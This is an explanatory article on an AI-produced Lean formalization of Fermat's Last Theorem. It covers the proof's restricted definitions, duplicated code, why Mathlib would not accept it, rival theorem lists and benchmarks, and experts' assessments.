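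There is a similar gap for representations. In the paper, a mod p representation is modular if it is isomorphic to one that comes from an eigenform. The Lean definition applies only to Frey packages and requires that the form's coefficients agree with the curve's point counts modulo a maximal ideal containing p. The ideal is needed because a coefficient is not always a whole number. For example, one form of level 23 has the coefficient a₂ = (−1 + √5)/2, a solution of x² + x − 1 = 0. Modulo a maximal ideal containing 5, this coefficient becomes 2, since 2² + 2 − 1 = 5.

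The step from matching coefficients to an isomorphism uses the fact that, for p > 2, the traces of the matrices determine an irreducible two-dimensional representation. Asher did not establish that Lean contains this step for the definition in question. In an excerpt that Anthropic published, Claude uses the argument on 13 August while planning the proof of another card, so the step may well be somewhere in the files.

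None of the differences that Asher investigated was a mathematical error in the Lean code or the literature. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because Asher covered only selected results and AI agents did the comparing. The second agent corrected mistakes by the first, and both may have missed others. It is also hard to be sure that a theorem is absent from 60,474 files with no comments, particularly if its name was machine-generated.

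### The theorems behind the famous names

In its own assessment of the proof, which Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude describes the versions of Ribet's, Wiles's, Mazur's and Langlands and Tunnell's theorems as "restricted". It also quotes a warning in the project's documentation that none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". The file PROOF-PATH.md in the published repository describes how strong each result is as proved.

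Anyone searching the repository for Mazur's theorem should read that file first. Mazur determined the possible groups of rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rational numbers. The agents needed to know only that the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible. They also proved some general results, such as that no elliptic curve over the rationals has a rational point of order 19, but this is only one case of Mazur's theorem. In April 2026, Buzzard challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem itself, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not meet that challenge.

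Claude also notes that modularity and semistability are properties of "a chosen equation" in this proof. The same curve has many equations, so a user with a different one must also prove that changing the equation does not affect either property.

### Repetition and upkeep

Repetition in the code is a more mundane obstacle. According to Claude's assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of all lines in these files are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project. That is between two and three million lines, about as much text as all of Mathlib. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

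Prove2Me's search, which DAPLab describes as a way for contributors to "reuse existing results rather than reprove them", finds only cards. Most of the project's theorems are helper lemmas, roughly 533,000 of them, inside individual proofs, where an agent working on another card would not normally see them. Proving each card in isolation let dozens of agents work without disturbing each other, but they often duplicated each other's lemmas.

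Another 31% of the project's bytes are automatically generated preambles. Lean automatically uses the instances and simp lemmas that a file loads. An "instance" records a fact, such as that the integers form a ring, so that theorems about rings apply to them, and a "simp lemma" is a rewriting rule for Lean's simplifier. A new import can bring in more of both and make a proof fail, so the preambles switch off the extra ones to keep each proof's environment the same. A proof copied into a normal Lean file would lose this protection.

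Upgrading the project also takes work. When the team moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) had to change, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, some of them 2,000 times the default and some with no limit at all, whereas Mathlib has five such settings.

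A Lean project can load only one version of Mathlib. By November 2026, Mathlib and several libraries built on it had moved to Lean 4.35 or later, so using the August proof as a library alongside current Mathlib requires another round of repairs.

All these figures come from Claude. The code is public, so others could check them, but hardly anyone seems to have measured the project independently. Ullrich (2026), one of the designers of Lean 4, measured its size the day after the announcement. He counted 60,475 modules, one more than Claude gives, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich thinks this is probably because Prove2Me puts statements and proofs in separate files. Two files for each of 29,511 cards make 59,022, nearly all of the modules. The average file length is much higher than the median, at about 220 lines, because some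 proofs are enormous.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured how people and AI systems structure Lean code, but left out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because building and analyzing it would have taken too much computation. It compared Mathlib with two other human-written libraries, one on computer science and one on physics, and four AI-written ones. Here "human-written" means that people review every contribution, even if an AI system drafted some of it.

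| Library | Written by | Lines | Inline claims per theorem | Text used only once | Instances | Private | Theorems stated twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 2.4 million | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 2% |
| CSLib | People | 49,000 | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0% |
| PhysLib | People | 207,000 | 0.64 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 1% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713,000 | 0.81 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 1% |
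| Tau Ceti | AI | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 1% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.8 million | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 1% |
| Atlas (Meta) | AI | 1.8 million | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 2% |

An inline claim is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can refer to it. A private declaration cannot be used in other files. The AI-written libraries have more of both. They also register fewer instances, so fewer general theorems apply to their objects automatically. "Text used only once" is the share of a library's text that belongs to declarations referred to by exactly one other declaration in the library.

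In the last column, only 1% or 2% of the theorems in the AI-written libraries are repeats, about the same as in Mathlib, compared with Claude's figure of two in five for Fermat's Last Theorem. The two counts may not use the same rules, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Heavy repetition is therefore not typical of AI-written Lean, and more likely came from how the agents divided up this proof.

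Some of the other differences may come from the code's purpose rather than from who wrote it. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library. These average 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, although people write and review them. When the only aim is to prove one theorem, as it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody needs to polish the lemmas for later users. But the archive resembles Mathlib in its instances and private declarations, so purpose does not explain everything. Asher and Pellegrino also caution that the AI-written libraries are younger and that Mathlib has had years of tidying.

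### Why Mathlib would not take it

Mathlib's maintainers would reject the proof in its present form. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks contributors to split large additions into many small, self-contained pull requests. They must also disclose any use of AI, vouch for all the code and understand whatever an AI system wrote. As of March 2026, the guide says AI-written code falls short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". It also warns people who don't want to learn to write Lean by hand that their contributions would create more work for the maintainers than they save.

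No person understands all 13 million lines, so nobody could vouch for them. More than 900 of the files also exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, while only two of Mathlib's own files do. The code has no comments because Anthropic removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, before publication.

Even tidy code would have to wait for reviewers. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025 and, according to Claude, more than 2,600 by the middle of 2026. Excluding boilerplate, the proof has 10.5 million lines, which would add another 21,000 pull requests of 500 lines each.

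Tidying the proof would not make it more general either. Mathlib's maintainers want a general statement that everybody can use, and even a correct human-written proof of Ceva's theorem drew the objection that it covered only triangles. For people who want to move quickly, the guide suggests a separate repository that builds on Mathlib, which is how Anthropic published the proof.

### What others could build on

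There is also a good case for reusing parts of the proof, because the agents had to define and develop many objects that Mathlib lacked. Besides the modular curves and Hecke algebras mentioned earlier, these include Galois representations of eigenforms; Néron models, which extend a curve or Jacobian over the rational numbers to the integers in the best possible way; and Tate curves, which describe an elliptic curve near a prime where it degenerates. Buzzard also mentions Fontaine theory, which turns questions about certain Galois representations into linear algebra.

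In a comment that Anthropic published with its announcement, Buzzard calls the products of AI formalization "robust enough to be built upon" and notes that the proof is "multi-layered". Five months earlier, he had objected that AI systems succeeded only where the definitions were short or already in Mathlib. In this proof, the agents wrote long definitions, proved theorems about them, and used those theorems in the next layer, repeating the process over about 30,000 cards. A badly wrong definition would probably have made some later theorem impossible to prove, as happened in Meta's textbook project. A definition that is merely narrow need not cause such a failure, so Buzzard's remark is compatible with Claude's criticisms.

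The agents themselves benefited from the layers. On 16 August, Claude expected a fairly long proof that certain power series have integral coefficients. A reviewing agent suggested that the result followed in a few lines from two lemmas already on the platform and a ring the agents had built that afternoon, and Claude confirmed this.

Claude recommends treating the code as a worked example. People would write general versions of the new definitions for Mathlib and consult the files to see which properties the later arguments need and which proof approaches work. This would avoid some of the trial and error but not the work of generalizing and reviewing. The files are also awkward to read. Buzzard found Lean sluggish when moving between them, even on a machine with 500 GB of memory, and preferred web pages that Anthropic had generated from the code.

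### Developments since September 2026

Buzzard's project at Imperial College London is continuing. On the day of the announcement, he wrote on Xena that Claude's proof achieves some of the project's aims and goes much further than his promised reduction to 1980s results. The project is still committed to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where its contributions already have their own label, and to producing an interactive document through which people can explore the modern proof. Buzzard considers the document perhaps the most important commitment, and he thought Anthropic was unlikely to write one, especially as Claude had followed the older route. He announced no change of route for his own project, and Claude's proof does not provide the project's general modularity lifting theorem.

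As of early December, nobody appears to have published a substantially shorter or cleaner version of Claude's proof. Asher and Pellegrino mention tools for this kind of work, including Proof-Refactor, which extracts separate lemmas from long proofs, and ProofOptimizer, which shortens machine-written ones. For Fermat's Last Theorem, removing the word-for-word copies would be an obvious start, since a program can find them by comparing text. Generalizing the definitions is harder, because changing one can break everything built on it.

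A project on another famous theorem has made reuse a goal. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a Lean proof that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops can shrink to a point is a sphere, up to continuous deformation. Mathematicians reviewed the main milestone statements, partly to make the results easier to build on. In Claude's run, AI agents did this review. But the paper cautions that a successful check does not make definitions ready for reuse. The team plans to remove duplication, generalize definitions and theorems, and turn the project into a library of geometric analysis. It may offer selected parts to Tau Ceti, the library in which AI systems write and review the code.

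Parts of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would also fit well in Tau Ceti, because it accepts AI-written code and keeps up with Mathlib. Every hour, a program looks for the newest usable version of Mathlib and proposes updating to it, unless an update is already in progress. AI workers repair whatever breaks, and the update goes in only after it passes the automatic tests, a check of the axioms and a review. This spreads the repairs out, whereas a separate project often needs thousands at once. Tau Ceti recommends a sister project, Lean Pool, as an archive for independent formalizations. A proof can go there whole, but it doesn't become part of a common library. No one has yet reported moving parts of Claude's proof into Mathlib or Tau Ceti.

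No one seems to have announced a second complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem either, in Lean or any other system. Translating Claude's proof into Isabelle, for example, would be a far bigger job than translating the Fair Games Theorem, because most of the number theory would have to be translated too. The Imperial project's current plan does not include a complete proof.

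## What the list measures now that it is full

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem filled the last gap on Wiedijk's page, so the combined count can't rise. The count had stopped being informative well before that, because it stayed at 99 while AI systems went from writing very little formal mathematics to formalizing whole textbooks.

### What the list was good for

For two decades the list gave users of very different systems the same targets. *Formalizing 100 Theorems* calls the systems with the highest counts "the more interesting systems for mathematics". Robert Kam's *Case Studies in Proof Checking*, which Wheeler quotes, used the list to call Coq and Mizar two of the most successful systems of the time.

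Lean users have argued about the list at length. Barton (2020) began a discussion in *lots of theorems*. People returned to it in 2023, when Commelin made the best case for such lists. He wrote that if outsiders choose the theorems, a library has to grow in directions its own contributors would avoid. Mathlib, for instance, is "famously bad at explicit computational exercises". He also thought Wiedijk's list had connected the communities around different proof assistants, though he admitted this was hard to quantify.

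The lack of exact statements divided the participants. Joseph Myers complained that names such as "The Partition Theorem" are obscure, and that for some entries it is unclear where the definition ends and the theorem begins. The triangle inequality is one of his examples:

```lean
import Mathlib

example {X : Type*} [MetricSpace X] (x y z : X) :
    dist x z ≤ dist x y + dist y z :=
  dist_triangle x y z
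```

A metric space is a set with a distance that obeys a few rules, one of which is the triangle inequality, so the proof here only cites the definition. If the points are pairs of coordinates and the distance is defined by Pythagoras's formula, the inequality has to be proved, usually with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is a separate entry on the list.

Mario Carneiro recalled that the omission was deliberate, because stating a theorem is part of the challenge. He compared the names to a Rorschach test, since you can learn something about a library from the statement it uses. This is a fair defence of using the list to compare systems, but it does little to justify the count, in which an easy reading of a name scores the same as a hard one. Kim Morrison joked that vague names at least discourage people from taking the scores too seriously.

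### What the count left out

Wiedijk himself calls the selection arbitrary and most of the theorems elementary. Buzzard complained in 2020 that the list gave "a very misleading impression" of how much mathematics remained to be formalized, because the vast majority of its theorems were already done. Alex Best, one of the people who formalized Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, doubted in 2023 that any list of this kind makes a good set of goals. He preferred results that open up a subject, such as theorems that many later proofs use.

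Myers thought the question behind the list was outdated. By July 2023, he thought, it was clear that people could formalize any individual result with enough effort, but not whether Mathlib could grow to 100 times its size, cover the main results of every field, and keep all of it working together. He suggested a red flag for several Lean entries whose proofs existed only in the obsolete Lean 3. Carneiro considered such breakage a serious weakness of Lean, since mathematics is supposed to "stay proved". Commelin replied that it should also "stay applicable", and that few systems achieve both.

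Myers considers it surprising how quickly the list was completed, but not that it could be completed. The page has no information about speed or effort.

The list can still show progress within individual proof assistants, most of which are missing some of the theorems. But the counts mean less than they did, because once one proof assistant has a proof, an AI system can often translate it for another, as Claude did with the Fair Games Theorem. A missing theorem may only mean that nobody has asked for a translation.

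### The theorems people missed

Wiedijk's second list has 41 theorems that people felt were missing from the first. They range from elementary ones, such as Thales' theorem, to some of the deepest results of the 20th century. A few could not have been on a list from 1999, because Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–2003, and Ben Green and Terence Tao proved their theorem on primes in arithmetic progression in 2004.

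The second list gives names only, without any record of formal proofs. The table covers five of the harder ones.

| Theorem | Content | Formal proof by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | Every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable | Coq, 2012 (Gonthier and colleagues) |
| Kepler conjecture | No packing of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges | HOL Light and Isabelle, 2014 (Thomas Hales and colleagues) |
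| Poincaré conjecture | A closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point is a sphere | Lean, 2026, with AI |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Every finite simple group is in one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions | Parts only; no complete proof reported |
| Atiyah–Singer index theorem | For certain differential equations on a curved space, the number of independent solutions minus the number of constraints depends only on topology | Unclear |

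The classification of finite simple groups is the obvious candidate for a harder final entry than Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof, by about a hundred mathematicians, runs to more than 10,000 pages and combines many results, including the Feit–Thompson and Gorenstein–Walter theorems. An AI system called Axiom Prover has proved the Gorenstein–Walter theorem in Lean, according to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. This theorem concerns simple groups in which a Sylow 2-subgroup, a subgroup whose size is the largest power of 2 dividing the group's size, has the structure of the symmetries of a regular polygon. The simple group with 168 elements is an example, because its subgroups of size 8 match the symmetries of a square. The theorem is that every such group is either the group of even permutations of seven objects or a member of one particular infinite family.

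Sophie Germain's theorem, one of the 41, now takes only a few lines to prove in Lean. It states that if p and 2p + 1 are both odd primes, then in any solution of xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ, p divides at least one of x, y and z. The proof is short because Lean has a proof that the equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers.

The omissions also include IP = PSPACE, a theorem about which problems an efficient verifier can settle by questioning an all-powerful prover. The main list has nothing from computational complexity, where formal proofs can be extremely long. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported de Bruijn factors of around 1,000 for three Isabelle projects on multi-tape Turing machines, whereas Wiedijk had measured values near 4. Most of the length was bookkeeping. The number of main-list theorems proved in a system is therefore a poor measure of how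 well it handles this field.

### Candidates for a new list

Barton had begun the 2020 discussion by recommending a list of fundamental theorems by Oliver Knill, a mathematician at Harvard, with the words "This is what I wish the 100 theorems list looked like." Knill chose theorems from many fields and gave each a short statement and explanation. Buzzard thought that Knill's list would give a far better picture of what remained to be done, and that the first challenge would be to state 90% of it in Lean.

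Knill's list has some of the same faults as the old one. Bhavik Mehta noticed that the pigeonhole principle and the Green–Tao theorem count equally. One entry only remarks that there is no theorem about the Mandelbulb, a three-dimensional relative of the Mandelbrot set. The statements also need checking. In 2023 Yaël Dillies found a misprint in Knill's statement of a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The conjecture is that a set of whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions of every length if the sum of their reciprocals is infinite, but Knill's version required only that the sum of the numbers be infinite. Damiano Testa wrote most of a disproof of that version in Lean, using the powers of 3. Their sum is infinite, but no three of them are equally spaced. If 3ᵃ < 3ᵇ < 3ᶜ were equally spaced, then 3ᵃ + 3ᶜ would equal 2·3ᵇ, which is impossible because 3ᶜ alone is at least 3·3ᵇ.

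In August 2023 Myers proposed that several communities compile 1,000 theorems together, because he wanted a list that did not depend on one person's taste. He had already suggested adding new results regularly, and counting a theorem as done only when all the mathematics behind it was part of a maintained library. The "1000+ theorems" project is close to this in size but takes its entries from Wikipedia. UniMath's *Wikipedia's list of theorems* describes the project's aim as recording formalizations in Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq, Lean, Metamath and Mizar. UniMath, which is not one of those six, keeps its own page for the same theorems, including Emily Riehl's proof of the Yoneda lemma, one of Wiedijk's 41 omissions. A list this long would give a better idea of a library's breadth, and one spectacular proof would hardly change the score. It still favours results with famous names over the unnamed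 lemmas that Best wanted.

*Top 100 Quantum Theorems* credits the "excitement and healthy competition" around Wiedijk's list as its inspiration. The idea arose in the summer of 2025 on Helgoland, the island where Werner Heisenberg worked out matrix mechanics a century earlier, and developed in discussions with the computer scientist Jens Palsberg. The new list's creators collected favourite theorems from contributors and call the result "equally arbitrary, of course". It would show how far formal libraries serve quantum physics and computing, which the old list does not cover. When it was announced, the first submissions were "trickling in" and a leaderboard for proof assistants was still to come.

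Buzzard's own candidate, Xena's *The Annals Challenge* (August 2026), presents 50 theorems published in the 2020s in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals. Buzzard's team wrote the Lean statements and added many of the necessary definitions to Mathlib. The statements cover about 20% of the journal's papers since 2020, which implies a total of roughly 250. One challenge is for people to state the rest, which Buzzard considers formidable because a single statement may involve objects that take years to learn and that Mathlib lacks. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes the grant behind the work and the planned collection of hundreds of statements from top journals.

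The Annals Challenge measures the share of recent theorems that Lean users can state and the share of those that they have proved. Wiedijk's list could not reveal a problem with stating theorems, because nearly all of its theorems use definitions that every large library already has.

The second score is rising quickly. Axiom Prover has solved 264 problems on the leaderboard, and at least seven of them have "annals" in their labels. Those are almost certainly from Buzzard's dataset, because the theorems match papers that the journal published in the 2020s. One is that a computer can multiply two n-digit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n log n. For million-digit numbers, the method taught in school takes about n² steps, or a trillion, while n log n is about 20 million (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor). Another is that every smooth closed curve in the plane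 passes through the corners of a rectangle of any given proportions.

| List | Size | How its creators chose the theorems | Latest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knill's fundamental theorems | 272 in 2023 | One mathematician's selection across many fields | Roughly 57 of an earlier 172, in Isabelle alone (2024 or before) |
| 1000+ theorems | More than 1,000 | Wikipedia's list of theorems | Unclear |
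| Top 100 Quantum Theorems | 100 | Contributors' favourites in quantum physics and computing | First submissions only |
| Annals Challenge | 50 | Papers in one leading journal since 2020 | At least 7 proved |

Other new benchmarks are specifically for AI systems. lean-eval, which runs the leaderboard, accepts hard theorems that need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib. Its organizers wanted most of them to be too hard for public models at launch, and dropped any problem that an AI prover called Aristotle could solve in one query. A solution only has to be correct and pass comparator. The organizers don't try to measure whether the code is readable or reusable, so a high score doesn't show that the problems Myers raised have been solved.

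*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tests something closer to the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited each final statement. The AI system receives the informal proof but must build the missing definitions and lemmas itself. Cabannes found that success depended less on the field of mathematics than on a model's ability to build this groundwork. Any fixed set of tasks will eventually be completed, as Wiedijk's was, so *Live lean triathlon* plans to add new theorems every six months.

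### How experts read the completion

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard wrote on Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the proof. He had already been 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was correctly proved, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, Claude had followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing to it.

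Buzzard was excited about what the proof implied for other work. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, mathematicians can expect to have new research formalized as they produce it, and refereeing should become much less painful. He was especially interested in the Langlands program, a large collection of results and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. Some of its papers rely on facts that are "known to the experts" but that nobody may have written down in full. A formal proof would show exactly what each paper assumes. Claude reported no such gaps in the established proof, so the run isn't evidence that they exist, but it does make Buzzard's forecast about finding them more plausible.

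Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote on Computational Complexity five days later that the formalization "hardly caused a stir". This was partly because OpenAI had announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem the day before, which drew more attention than a formal version of a theorem from the 1990s. Fortnow's larger point was that people now use Lean differently. They no longer need to write it by hand, and some use it like a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow. His remark about the reaction is good evidence of how fast expectations had changed, but it doesn't measure the achievement, which Anthropic says people had expected to take years.

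The most sceptical assessment comes from Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who have spent years formalizing mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they call Claude's proof impressive but think the code "probably has little ongoing value". Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so they judge the formalization by what people can do with it, such as finding generalizations, connecting fields and improving definitions. They contrast it with the Navier–Stokes proof, where the text was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version gave mathematicians a real reason to believe the result. Hales had earlier formalized his proof of the Kepler conjecture for a similar reason, to convince people who were unsure of it.

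Buzzard signed this assessment six weeks after his enthusiastic post. The two are compatible, since the post is mainly about what AI systems can do and the assessment is about whether this particular code is worth keeping. The duplication and narrow definitions in the files support the sceptics, as does a case from February 2026 that Avigad and colleagues describe. The company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formalization of Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians had begun. The group found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again, still with help from AI, and threw it away. The group had strong reason to use the code, so its experience counts for a lot, although the code came from a different, earlier system.

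Avigad and colleagues argue that a poor formalization of known results is worse than none, because it could discourage people from doing the job well. That worry is reasonable, but Fermat's Last Theorem is not yet an example, because Buzzard's project to formalize it has continued.

Buzzard's prediction about new research began to come true within weeks. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI or others have since retracted three because of a sign error, and none had a Lean version. This is weak evidence that formal checking works. Even if Lean made no difference, three randomly chosen papers would all come from the other 55% about one time in six, and these three may share a single mistake. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet systematically tested the Lean code released with the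 other papers. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the formal statements in the release differ from the written ones, some significantly, so a paper can come with a correct Lean proof of a theorem that it does not contain.
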